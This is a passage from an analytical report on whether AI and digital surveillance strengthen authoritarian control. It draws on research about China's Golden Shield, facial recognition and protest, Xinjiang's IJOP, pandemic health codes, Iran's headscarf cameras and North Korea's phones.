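| Price per million tokens | Per day | Per year | Per inhabitant per year |
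|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $22,100 | $8 million | $0.47 |
| $4.40 | $972,000 | $355 million | $21 |
| $25 | $5.5 million | $2 billion | $119 |

The two higher prices probably overstate the cost, because they are typical of what developers charge for text that a model writes, and developers charge less for text that it reads. Even so, reading everything with the cheapest model costs less than a bus ticket per person, while using the most expensive one would be a serious expense in a national budget.

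Human readers would cost far more. Front-line censors at Chinese companies have checked about 10,000 items a day, according to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*, or about one every three seconds over an eight-hour shift. If the 13,000 tokens came as 130 short messages, East Germany would have needed 221,000 such readers at work every day, more than twice the Stasi's full-time staff. At $4.40 per million tokens, the machine does one reader's work for about $1,600 a year.

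The Stasi used informants to decide what was worth reading rather than trying to read everything. Informants also heard things that nobody would have put in a letter, and they could ask questions, or join a group and set its members against each other.

The sum also leaves out most of a surveillance state's expenses, including cameras, phone taps, storage and the analysis of video, which takes far more computing than text. It assumes that the model reads each message once, although spotting a conspiracy may require rereading months of messages from several people together. The police still have to investigate the alerts and make arrests. The amount of text may also grow because language models generate text, which a government that wants to read everything would have to pay to process.

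China's budget suggests that reading people's communications was never the main expense. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) cites a Taiwanese estimate that the country spent 1,332 billion yuan, or $198.5 billion, on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget. That is about $140 per person. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, thinks it is still unclear whether AI has much reduced this spending.

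### Known suspects and unknown opponents

Most of the documented successes of automated surveillance involve people who had already shown their opposition in public. When the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, set off protests, Turkish police compared street footage with social media profiles and detained about 2,000 protesters and journalists, according to The Insider. Belarusian security services searched recordings of the 2020 and 2021 marches and imprisoned people years afterwards. By 2022, the Sfera face recognition system, which Moscow introduced so that passengers could pay for the metro, had led to the detention of 141 people over protests, as Sania and colleagues report. Police also arrested former protesters shortly before major holidays, in case they protested again.

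In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) treat confirming a suspect's identity and finding an opponent whom nobody suspects yet as fundamentally different tasks. A system can confirm an identity by comparing one face with another, but to find an unknown opponent it has to assess everybody, and nearly everybody is harmless.

Any system for identifying a regime's opponents needs a threshold above which a person counts as a risk. If the police lower it, they miss fewer opponents (false negatives) but flag more innocent people (false positives), and raising it has the opposite effect. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and argue that better AI can change the tradeoff but never eliminate it.

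The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait the police are looking for. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a million people of whom ten are real threats, and a system that is 99% accurate. If it judges 99% of threats and 99% of innocent people correctly, it finds nearly all ten threats, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. In general,

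share of flagged people who are real threats = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, h the share of threats that the system finds and f the share of innocent people it flags. Here b is 0.00001, h is 0.99 and f is 0.01, so the answer is about 0.001. Only one person in a thousand on the list is a real threat.

The list still narrows a million people down to 10,000, whom the police can check again. A second test that is also 99% accurate, and whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, would clear all but about 100 of the innocent people. The table compares adding a second test with raising the threshold, using made-up error rates.

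| Method | Threats found (of 10) | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check, 99% accurate | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| Higher threshold: finds 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 |
| Very high threshold: finds 50%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 5 | 100 |
| Two independent checks, each 99% accurate | 9.8 | 100 |

Two checks are clearly better than one strict check only if their mistakes are independent, and they rarely are. Any model that uses the same search history will flag a novelist researching bombs. If the second check wrongly flags 10% of the innocent people on the first list rather than 1%, about 1,000 remain flagged, and if it flags half, about 5,000 do.

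Human review doesn't necessarily help. The Israeli military says its analysts verified the targets that a system called Lavender recommended in Gaza, but according to investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the target was male. Reviewing 10,000 cases properly takes a long time, which removes much of the speed that made the system attractive.

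The police can also avoid searching the whole population. Suppose they start with 1,000 contacts of a known dissident, 50 of whom are active themselves. The same 99% accurate system would find nearly all 50 and wrongly flag only nine or ten people. False positives are therefore a much smaller problem for a regime whose opponents know each other than for one that fears a lone assassin. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach", but a regime can break up an opposition movement without one.

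They also think that rulers cannot set the threshold very low, because wrongful punishments cause resentment and reduce their legitimacy. This political argument may not apply to a regime that no longer needs support, which would have less reason to care. Stalin's NKVD, which had quotas for arrests, hardly tried to avoid false positives, and in Xinjiang simple rules allowed mass detention with little attempt at accuracy.

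Still, false positives use up resources as well as goodwill. The regime needs people to arrest, guard and feed 10,000 prisoners, who produce little while they are held. Wrongful arrests can also create opponents. If one in every hundred turned a friend or relative into an active opponent, 10,000 arrests would add 100 opponents to the original ten. A ruler with robot guards and robot workers might be able to ignore these problems, but one who has automated only surveillance cannot.

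A regime that tolerates false positives will still miss opponents who never come near the threshold. The 99% in the example is assumed only for people who behave as the model predicts, and a careful conspirator tries to behave differently.

### When people hide what they think

Rulers had this problem long before computers. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called it the dictator's dilemma: repression stops people from complaining, so the ruler no longer knows how many are unhappy. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) says this is why authoritarian governments set up petition systems and run opinion polls that only officials may read.

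In a 2023 abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that the more a government represses people, the less its AI models can learn about dissent. Models learn from what people write, and people under a repressive government leave out what they really think. Yang calls this problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

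Yang tested this on censorship. Farrell explains that the experiment used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, and a model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity. The model's accuracy fell as censorship and repression increased. It fell further during crises, when people suddenly wrote things they had previously kept to themselves. Adding more Weibo posts to the training data barely helped, because those posts had the same gaps. Adding Chinese-language data from Twitter did help, because people had written more freely there.

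Yang presented the same findings again in 2025, under the name "authoritarian data problem", in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. They concern the censorship of posts, so they are only indirect evidence about finding opponents, who may never write anything a censor would block.

Foreign data is only a partial remedy because, as Law points out, people on Weibo and WeChat use slang and coded phrases that differ from the way Chinese speakers write on Western sites. Law therefore advises Chinese dissidents who post abroad to write as plainly as possible, so that the censors cannot collect examples of coded language from them.

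Yang's result probably applies less strongly to the language models of 2026. They learn from text from all over the world, much of it by people who could write freely, and training on such text is close to the remedy that worked in the experiment. They can also follow instructions about a topic without labelled examples, as the Baidu-linked dataset illustrates.

However, censorship affects these models too. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) notes that Baidu's encyclopedia has over 27 million entries, while the Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, has 1.3 million. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that government control of the media influences models' output, and Fortune (2026) reports that the effect may extend beyond Chinese-built AI. But a model whose answers are biased in Mao Zedong's favour can still recognise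 an insult to him. Slanted training data is therefore less of a problem for censoring what people write than for learning what they think.

Evidence on systems in use is mixed. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, tested a censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells to others, and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. They concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. The system is therefore mediocre at censorship but may be useful to police, who can combine many weak signals about one person.

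A model can at best infer an unexpressed opinion from a person's movements, purchases and friends, and people who know this can leave their phones at home. China still seems to get much of this information from human beings. Weber quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who credits the regime's ability to suppress dissent to millions of informers and spies more than to cameras or AI. Police officers still visit dissidents, Tibetans and Uyghurs in person.

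Hidden opinions are less dangerous to a ruler if they are also hidden from other opponents. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which heavy repression leaves the ruler's popularity unclear to both the ruler and the opposition. People who privately hate the government are unlikely to march if they have no idea how many others do too. The danger comes when some event shows them how many they are, and the police then have very little time to respond.

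After a fatal fire in Ürümqi in November 2022, thousands of people in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres away, protested against Covid lockdowns. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to search for. Two years later, tens of thousands of students in Henan province began cycling 65 kilometres through the night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng to eat dumplings. Weber counts both as notable failures of a security system whose main aim is to prevent large crowds. The authorities had been watching the cyclists with cameras and drones for weeks, but most of them were not opponents of the regime, and they were waving the national flag.

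## Do governments with more digital surveillance spend less on winning consent?

China has built the world's largest surveillance system while raising spending on pensions and other benefits, so surveillance has not replaced benefits there. However, there is some evidence that Chinese counties that got surveillance early increased welfare spending more slowly than others, and better evidence that facial recognition reduces protest.

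### Paying everyone or arresting a few

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) makes the best-known argument that surveillance makes rulers less generous. It divides a regime's opponents into radicals, who are likely to start a protest, and moderates, who might join one. Radicals are expensive to buy off, and they may take the money and protest anyway. Arresting them is cheaper, provided the police know who they are. A ruler who can't identify the radicals has to win over the moderates instead, using public services and welfare available to everyone, to keep them from joining a protest.

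Some made-up figures show how this depends on information. Suppose a county has 100,000 residents, of whom 100 are radicals. A welfare programme costs 50 yuan per resident, or 5 million yuan, and each arrest costs 10,000. If the police can identify every radical, they need only 100 arrests, which cost 1 million. If only one in a hundred of the people they arrest is a radical, they need 10,000 arrests, which cost 100 million. The programme costs as much as 500 arrests, so the ruler saves money by dropping it if more than one arrest in five catches a radical. A ruler whose system flags a thousand people for each real threat would do better to keep paying for welfare.

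Xu's theory applies to stable dictatorships that do not depend on oil or similar income. It concerns what rulers give the public and does not predict that they can stop paying their generals and officials.

### The Golden Shield counties

Xu tested the theory on about 2,860 Chinese counties, using the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that reached different places at different times. The first phase, which some areas finished by 2005, linked population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. When a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes a complaint to higher authorities) booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras, and pilot counties completed it in 2008, 2010 and 2012.

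The study uses a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in counties with the system) − (change in counties without it)

The subtraction removes permanent differences between counties, such as one always having spent more on police, and anything that affected all counties in the same year. It gives the wrong answer if the two groups would have followed different trends anyway. Xu found that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and ran a second model that accounts for each county's spending in the previous year. If their assumptions are wrong, the first method should overstate the effect and the second should understate it.

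By these estimates, spending on local police, prosecutors and courts rose 3.6% to 11.6% more in counties that had completed the first phase than elsewhere. These figures exclude most of the cost of the Golden Shield, because the central government paid it. The camera pilots led to about 0.1 extra political arrests per county per year, against an average of 0.13, so arrests nearly doubled. That is still only roughly 60 more recorded arrests a year across 660 pilot counties, although the database of political prisoners that Xu used is incomplete.

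Xu also estimated how the first phase changed each part of a county's annual budget, compared with counties that had not finished it.

| Local spending | Difference per county (million yuan) |
|---|---|
| Police, prosecutors and courts | +28.8 |
| Welfare | −30.7 |
| Agriculture | −9.9 |
| Education | −4.3 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |

The reductions add up to about 60% more than the increase in security spending, so the counties were not simply moving money from welfare to the police. These reductions are relative, though, and Xu notes that spending on welfare and public goods still grew in the surveillance counties, but less than elsewhere.

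Evidence from the camera phase is weaker. Pilot counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds and smaller harvests of grain, cotton and oil crops than they would otherwise have had, but showed no clear change in welfare centres or school places. Xu treats harvests as a sign of how much the government spends on agriculture. Harvests are a strange measure of the government's effort to win people over, and a county might well get more cameras and grow less simply because its towns are expanding onto farmland.

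The spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase and long before the police had useful facial recognition. Xu identified the counties with the system from a list of about 40 prefectures (the administrative level above counties) whose police had won awards for completing it, and those police may be unusual in other ways. A county leader is also a poor proxy for a dictator, because county leaders want promotion, which depends on keeping order, and Beijing bears some of the political consequences if they neglect welfare.

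### Facial recognition and protest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied newer technology and a different outcome in *AI-tocracy* (2023). (Cao, Li and Yue's study of censorship software has the same title.) They drew 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They also searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts and found 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

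A simple comparison of places with more and less facial recognition would mislead, because police buy it in response to protests. Beraja and colleagues found that when unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The places with the most facial recognition might therefore have the most protests even if the technology reduced them.

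To get around this they used the weather, which affects whether people come out to protest and which the police cannot control. An algorithm chose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest. Weather alone was a weak predictor, so the algorithm also took into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Beraja and colleagues then tested whether weather that favoured protest had less effect where the police had already bought more AI:

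unrest = a × AI stock + b × weather + c × (weather × AI stock) + controls + error

In the main estimate, b is 0.92 and c is −0.23, so one standard deviation more AI lowers the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter, from 0.92 to 0.69. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. AI combined with high-resolution cameras reduced the effect of the weather by more than half, while cameras alone did not reduce it. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects well-run local governments buying more technology.

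Even if the weather is random, cities choose whether to buy facial recognition, and those that do may be cracking down in other ways too. Beraja and colleagues checked two other possible explanations, police hiring and local politicians' career incentives, and neither explained the result. But in average weather, larger combined stocks of AI and cameras were associated with more unrest, presumably because police buy them where they expect trouble. The study therefore shows that the technology dampens surges of unrest, but not that it reduces unrest overall.

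A year after buying AI, police departments were still hiring officers, but fewer of them, and more of the recruits had desk jobs. This is direct evidence that automated surveillance saves some labour. The purchases also helped the companies that sold it. In the two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products (48.6% more). Around half of the extra products were for commercial customers, and these companies were more likely to start exporting. Repression usually hurts an economy, so a form of it that helps one industry is unusually attractive to a government.

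Beraja and colleagues do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI. They also have no data on what local governments gave their residents, so they cannot tell whether governments with more facial recognition became less generous.

A newer conference paper, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026), reaches a similar result with better data on both cameras and protests. It compares camera locations, mapped from 8.2 million street images, with 136,330 protests. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras without facial recognition only kept protests from happening within 200 metres of the most heavily watched spots, and some protests may have moved a few streets away. The correlation does not show whether facial recognition caused the difference between cities. The paper has almost fifteen times as many protests as GDELT had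 episodes of unrest, which suggests that news reports miss a great deal, although the two sources count different things.

### Fear or satisfaction?

Fewer protests could mean that people are frightened or that they are content. If they are content, surveillance would be helping the government win consent rather than do without it.

There is some evidence that digital surveillance makes people afraid to protest, or at least more cautious. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu 2023) reports an experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Some read about digital surveillance on campus, some about surveillance by people, and others about neither. Both kinds of surveillance made students less willing to protest, partly because they expected fewer others to join in. Surveillance by people also reduced trust and made the regime seem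 less legitimate. Digital surveillance had only a small effect on trust and no statistically significant effect on perceived legitimacy.

If this holds outside the experiment, cameras can deter people much as the Stasi's informants did while doing far less damage to trust. But students who feel watched may not tell a researcher what they think of the regime, and reading about surveillance is milder than living with it. Xu also used a national survey that was under way when explosions killed 173 people in the port of Tianjin in August 2015. Online surveillance and censorship increased tenfold immediately after the explosions. People interviewed after them were less confident about speaking freely or petitioning the government than those interviewed just before, but trusted other people as much.

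Other evidence links surveillance to public satisfaction. Feng, Ma and colleagues, in *Keeping an Eye on the Villain*, found that crime fell faster in Chinese cities with denser camera networks between 2014 and 2019. More surveillance was also associated with a greater sense of security and more satisfaction with the government. Cameras that catch thieves and identify protesters are both a public service and a tool of repression, and the Chinese government promotes them to the public. *Reassurance and pride* (2026) examines how the state justifies two national camera networks in 8,096 posts from government and state-media accounts. This promotion suggests that the government still cares about consent, since it would otherwise have little reason to write the posts.

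Either effect may wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, found that surveillance in China makes people more compliant in everyday matters, but that this effect weakens as they get used to it.

### Surveillance on top of other methods

Other dictatorships also seem to have added digital surveillance to their older methods of control. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) found that dictatorships that used more digital repression had a lower risk of protest. They also relied more on torture and imprisonment, probably because identifying opponents makes it easier to imprison them. The study also counts censorship, disinformation and internet shutdowns as digital repression, so it cannot isolate the effect of surveillance.

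Frantz and colleagues point out that the same technology can help a government win support, since a city that collects more data can provide better services and deny them to critics. Venezuela did something like this with fairly simple software. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and gave officials a program to search them. According to research that Xu cites, the people on the list then lost 5% of their earnings, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

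In China, officials have used Dibao, the country's minimum-income payments, for security purposes. The political scientist Jennifer Pan, whose research is discussed in China Books Review's *Buying time*, found that people in areas that did this were just as likely to join collective action as people in other areas. Areas that had done it for some time also had more protests about welfare, and their local governments had less legitimacy. Tying benefits to surveillance may therefore be a poor way to win support.

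Much of this work still requires people. SSRC's *Under Watchful Eyes* describes neighbourhood agents who regularly visit residents considered a threat to stability, keep records of who moves in and out, and try to settle complaints before they lead to protests. Agents who fail to do this lose points and pay.

### What China spends

China's national budget shows little sign that the government is spending less on winning consent. Spending on social security and employment rose by 191% between 2013 and 2024, while total spending doubled, according to ChinaPower's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* (2025). The trend continued as facial recognition spread. Social security spending rose by 51% between 2019 and 2025, compared with 20% for the budget as a whole, according to MERICS's *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* (2026). A broader measure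 that also covers education and healthcare grew by 9.5% in 2025, and Bloomberg's *China Runs Record Budget Deficit as Social Spending Growth Soars* (2026) describes the rise in social welfare spending as the fastest since 2017.

Some of this money goes to people with little political influence. Chinese government subsidies to the social insurance funds grew by 10.8% in 2025, mainly because of higher subsidies for the pensions and health insurance of rural people and of city residents without jobs, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026).

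These figures do not refute Xu, who compared counties with one another. Welfare spending might have grown even faster without surveillance, and we cannot tell from a national total. An ageing population also raises pension spending, however popular the government thinks it is. China also started from a low level, and MERICS estimates its social spending at about 11% of GDP in 2025, compared with 20% in Bulgaria and 31% in Germany in 2024.

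Domestic security spending is harder to track. The central government spent 244 billion yuan on public security in 2025, but most domestic security spending is local, and the ministry's report does not give a national total. The Taiwanese estimate for "stability maintenance" in 2019 was more than five times as large, which suggests how much the central figure leaves out. Spending on surveillance alone is even harder to track. ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* explains that many local agencies buy the equipment and the state withholds much of the information. It is therefore unclear whether security or welfare spending has grown faster since 2019.

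The welfare figures also include pensions for public officials. According to MERICS, these pensions make up more than a third of social security spending in the national budget, while very little goes to services such as child welfare and care for the elderly.

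## How closely can automated systems control everyday behaviour?

Automated systems can already stop a person from boarding a train, entering a shopping centre or playing a foreign film. They are much less reliable at making a whole population obey a rule it hates. China, Iran and North Korea have all tried to control daily life partly by machine, and the attempts that lasted also relied on large numbers of people to enforce the rules.

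### From a rule to a penalty

A machine can only enforce a rule that it can check. It can use a database query to check a ban on using a phone registered in somebody else's name, but it can't check an order to "be loyal". Once the system has linked a breach to a person, it can apply a penalty automatically wherever people already need automated approval, for instance to make a payment, buy a ticket or get through a gate.

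Automated systems can punish or deter people without changing what they want. Blocking a known protester at a station gate punishes that person and deters anyone who stays at home because they expect to be blocked. It changes someone's mind only if they would now stay at home even if they could get through. To change minds, governments still use schools, propaganda and, in Xinjiang, internment camps.

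China has no national social credit score for its citizens, though many people outside the country believe that everyone there has one and that it falls when they jaywalk or criticise the party. The term "social credit" covers a loose collection of blacklists, company records and local experiments, which the government set out to coordinate in a 2014 plan. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) states that "a social credit system tracks behaviour across domains", which makes social credit sound more unified than it is.

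The Supreme People's Court keeps the list that most resembles the popular picture of China's social credit system. It names people who have disobeyed a court judgment, usually by not paying a debt, and ticket systems automatically refuse to sell them flights or seats on high-speed trains. By the end of 2018, these systems had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy a flight. But a court decides who goes on the list, and people can get off it by paying. Some cities also experimented with points. Residents of Rongcheng started with 1,000 points, gained more for things like volunteering and lost some for things like traffic offences, which officials often recorded by hand. A high score brought minor benefits such as cheaper heating.

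### Xinjiang's policing platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) comes much closer to controlling daily life. Police in Xinjiang have used it against Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims since about 2016. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) draws on a security company's reverse engineering of the phone app that officials use with the platform. If the person driving a car was not its registered owner, the app prompted an official to investigate. It also flagged people who used an unusual amount of electricity, left their home district without permission, often avoided using their front door, or had any of 51 network tools, such as WhatsApp, on their phones.

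Checkpoints turned these flags into limits on movement. The authorities forbade some people to leave China, kept others in their home district or out of public places, and put others under house arrest or in camps. Human Rights Watch compares this with the Mao era, when people had to stay where they were registered. It says the new limits vary in strictness, so workers the economy needs can still travel.

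ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, used to get past checkpoints by pretending to be a wealthy Han Chinese student who had forgotten her ID. In 2019 she forgot to pretend and scanned her card at a shopping centre. An alarm went off, and the guards pulled her aside.

In one week of June 2017, the IJOP flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to classified bulletins obtained by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports that officials sent 15,683 of them to camps, formally detained another 706 and put 2,096 under surveillance. Officials could not yet reach 5,508. They interned 83% of the roughly 18,900 people they could reach, so human review did little to correct the system's flags.

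The reasons for detention were often trivial. Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The list includes a woman who had received four phone calls from her sister abroad and a man who had studied the Quran in the 1980s. Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about one detainee in ten, and did not accuse even those people of violence.

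An official who had worked with the system told Human Rights Watch that quotas led police to arrest people almost at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Later there were so many checks that officials stopped doing them seriously. They asked villagers leading questions, such as whether they had been in the fields all week, and recorded that everything was fine. The app also scored officials on the tasks they completed, which may have encouraged them to fill in forms without checking anything.

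Controlling daily life in Xinjiang took a great deal of labour. Excluding paramilitary police, the region had 478 police and other security staff per 100,000 inhabitants in 2017, compared with 212 in China as a whole, according to figures quoted in *Policing East Turkistan* (Carrdus, 2023). The Jamestown Foundation estimates that the government set up 7,500 small street-corner police stations and was advertising for about 12 assistant officers for each, or 90,000 in all. Since 2014 the authorities have also sent 200,000 officials to visit people's homes, ask questions and enter the answers into the apps.

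Many of the assistant police recruited in Xinjiang came from the groups they were policing. Zenz and Leibold (2019), in *Securitizing Xinjiang*, found that these jobs offered high salaries and required little education, which attracted many applicants from ethnic minorities. They regard the employment itself as a way of keeping the region stable. Even at its most coercive, the government was paying some of the people it was repressing to cooperate.

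iNFOnews reported that by 2021 the authorities had removed the armoured vehicles, most of the razor wire and many of the cameras, but people were still afraid. The anthropologist Darren Byler told DW that checkpoints have become less intrusive while the tracking of faces, number plates and online behaviour continues. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that some camps appear to have closed, but that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims remain in prison.

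Nobody can say whether the camps changed what people believe, because inmates had a strong incentive to appear transformed. They earned points for "ideological transformation", study and discipline, and the points affected whether they could contact their families and when they could leave.

### Health codes

China's pandemic health codes applied a simpler rule to far more people. They began in Hangzhou in February 2020 and soon covered most of the country. A phone app showed a green, yellow or red code based on where the user had been and whether they might be infected. People without a green code could lose access to transport and public places, and some could not leave home. A guard or shop assistant usually checked the screen, but officials could change anyone's colour remotely.

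Some people had to quarantine because a phone company had got their location wrong, and they had no workable way to appeal. Anastasopoulos and Lian think that mistakes like this built up the anger that people later expressed in protests. The codes still worked for nearly three years, probably because most people wanted protection from the virus and accepted the rule's purpose.

In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, used Covid-19 health codes against bank depositors. Several rural banks had frozen their customers' savings, and depositors were travelling to the city to demand their money. A city inquiry found that officials had turned the codes of 1,317 depositors red, which restricted their movement, although 871 of them were not in Zhengzhou. This repression took no arrests and hardly any staff, but it became a national scandal, and the city punished five officials.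 On 10 July about a thousand depositors still protested in Zhengzhou, and men in plain clothes beat some of them.

That autumn people turned against the Covid controls. In October a protester hung banners attacking them from Sitong Bridge in Beijing, and the blank-paper protests followed in late November. On 7 December the government dropped most of the controls, though police continued to detain people who had taken part in the protests. The protests were one reason for the change, but the controls were also expensive and the virus was spreading despite them. The system could easily immobilise any one person, but it was not much help against crowds in many cities at once, because turning whole cities' health codes red would have meant more of the lockdowns people were protesting against.

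### Iran's dress-code cameras

Iran used similar technology to enforce its headscarf rule, which many people had rejected from the start. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf, and months of protests followed. From April 2023 the police did much of the enforcement remotely, using cameras to look for unveiled women in cars and sending text messages to the cars' owners.

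Iran International describes an app called Nazer that lets police officers and vetted members of the public report a car's number plate and the time and place of a headscarf violation. Each report triggers an automatic warning, and repeat offenders may lose the car. The authorities also flew drones over public places and installed face recognition at the gate of a Tehran university, according to the Irish Examiner's *Iran electronically scans women for headscarf violations, UN report warns*.

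The police automated the warnings but not the impounding of cars. By their own count, they sent almost a million warnings in the two months to mid-June 2023 and impounded about 2,000 cars, or one for every 500 warnings. Many women in Tehran kept uncovering their hair. In December 2024 the government postponed a harsher dress-code law. Anastasopoulos and Lian judge that the cameras were already failing before the uprising of January 2026.

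Iran had more success when it used technology against a few known people. In September 2024 it deactivated the SIM cards of journalists and activists, which restricted their access to banking and other essential services. They had to report for interrogation to regain access (Religion Unplugged, *Iran Ramps Up Efforts To Target Women And Girls By Using Technology*).

### North Korea's phones

China and Iran mostly penalised people after an act, but North Korea designed its phones to make some acts impossible. North Koreans have perhaps six or seven million mobile phones, which cannot reach the global internet. For about a decade, the phones have opened only files with a digital signature from the state or from the phone itself, so a South Korean drama on a memory card will not play. One phone, which the news site Daily NK smuggled out in 2024 and the BBC examined, took a screenshot every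 five minutes and stored it where the user could not open it. When someone typed "oppa", which South Korean women often use for a boyfriend, the phone changed it to "comrade".

The screenshots matter only if somebody looks at them, so officials stop people and inspect their phones. Under a 2020 law, people can be sentenced to years in a labour camp for watching South Korean programmes and to death for distributing them. Some technically skilled users have found ways round the signature check, and many people watch foreign films on other devices. Outsiders cannot easily tell how common this is.

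### Why people comply

Since Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968, economists have usually assumed that people break a rule when they gain more from it than they expect to lose:

expected penalty = chance of punishment × size of punishment

Suppose a woman values driving with her hair uncovered at $5 a day, and the fine is $200. If her chance of being fined is 1% a day, the expected penalty is $2 and she drives uncovered. If the chance is 5%, the expected penalty is $10 and she covers her hair.

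Cameras raise the chance of detection, but the chance of punishment also depends on how many other people break the rule. If the police can process 1,000 fines of $200 a day and 20,000 women drive uncovered, each has a 5% chance of a fine, or an expected penalty of $10. If 200,000 do, the chance falls to 0.5% and the expected penalty to $1. If driving uncovered is worth $5 to each woman, the threshold is 40,000 women. Defiance dies out below that number, because the expected penalty is more than $5, and can spread above it.

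Better cameras make no difference once the police see more offenders than they can fine. Taking fines directly from bank accounts would remove the limit of 1,000 fines a day. A ruler facing mass disobedience therefore gains more from automating penalties than from automating detection, though penalising 200,000 people a day also makes a lot of enemies.

The formula needs a correction for places such as Xinjiang, where the police also punish people who obey. The incentive to obey there depends on how much obedience lowers the risk of punishment. If 12% of people who break a rule and 10% of those who keep it end up in a camp, obedience lowers the risk by only two percentage points. Somebody who would pay $100,000 to stay out of a camp would still give up $2,000 for that reduction. If the police fill their quotas entirely at random, obedience doesn't lower the risk at all. The analyst Samantha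 Hoffman told ICIJ that unpredictability is part of how state terror works, because people don't know when they are "not OK". This uncertainty probably makes them more cautious, but only while they believe that caution helps.

People also censor themselves, which makes them look more obedient than they are. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification and used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody. In Kuran's account, each person will protest openly once enough others do. In a group of ten, for example, the first person might protest alone, the second and third once two others are protesting, the fourth once three are, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Only the first protests, because nobody else will join just one person. If the second becomes slightly angrier and is willing to join one protester, the third will follow, and eventually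 all ten will protest. Until the second person joined, a surveillance system that records what people do would have recorded one protester and nine apparently loyal citizens.

### Is it a bluff?

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that much of the power of AI surveillance is a "panopticon bluff". The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate at any time, so all of them had to behave as if the guard was watching. On this view, people obey because they believe the system sees everything, and the government gets far more obedience than its monitoring alone could produce. This obedience is fragile, because people who see the system fail may stop being afraid.

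Tehran fits this well, because every uncovered woman who drove past a camera and kept her car showed others that the risk was small. To support the general claim, Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people trust an algorithm less after they see it make a mistake. But that research was about whether people would rely on an algorithm's forecasts, and someone may have no faith in a policing system and still be afraid of it.

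Xinjiang is harder to explain with the bluff theory. The system's mistakes there were obvious to anyone whose neighbour disappeared over a phone call, yet people remained afraid. The kind of mistake seems to matter, because people who see others break the rules undetected learn that they can too, while people who see the innocent sent to a camp learn that they may be next. Xinjiang's government was also not bluffing, since it detained an estimated one million people. Fear did later allow it to take down some of the razor wire, so people's beliefs about the system may now partly replace checkpoints.

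Carrozza and colleagues note that recorded protests elsewhere in China have kept rising as surveillance has spread. Many are about unpaid wages, seized land or demolished homes. People who have lost their savings or their house have a lot to gain from protesting, so they may do so even if they correctly believe the police will identify them.

| System | Main targets | Usual penalty | Who enforces it | Outcome |
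|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJOP, Xinjiang, since about 2016 | About 13 million Turkic Muslims | Internment, limits on movement | Dense police force, 200,000 visiting officials | Heavy control continues |
| Health codes, China, 2020–22 | Almost everyone | Loss of access to transport and public places | Guards and staff at entrances | Lasted nearly three years, ended amid protests |
| Dress-code cameras, Iran, since 2023 | Women | Warning, sometimes loss of the car | Police and vetted members of the public | Widespread defiance |
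| Phone controls, North Korea, for about a decade | Phone owners | Blocked files, prison or death | Inspectors and neighbourhood units | Control continues, with some evasion |

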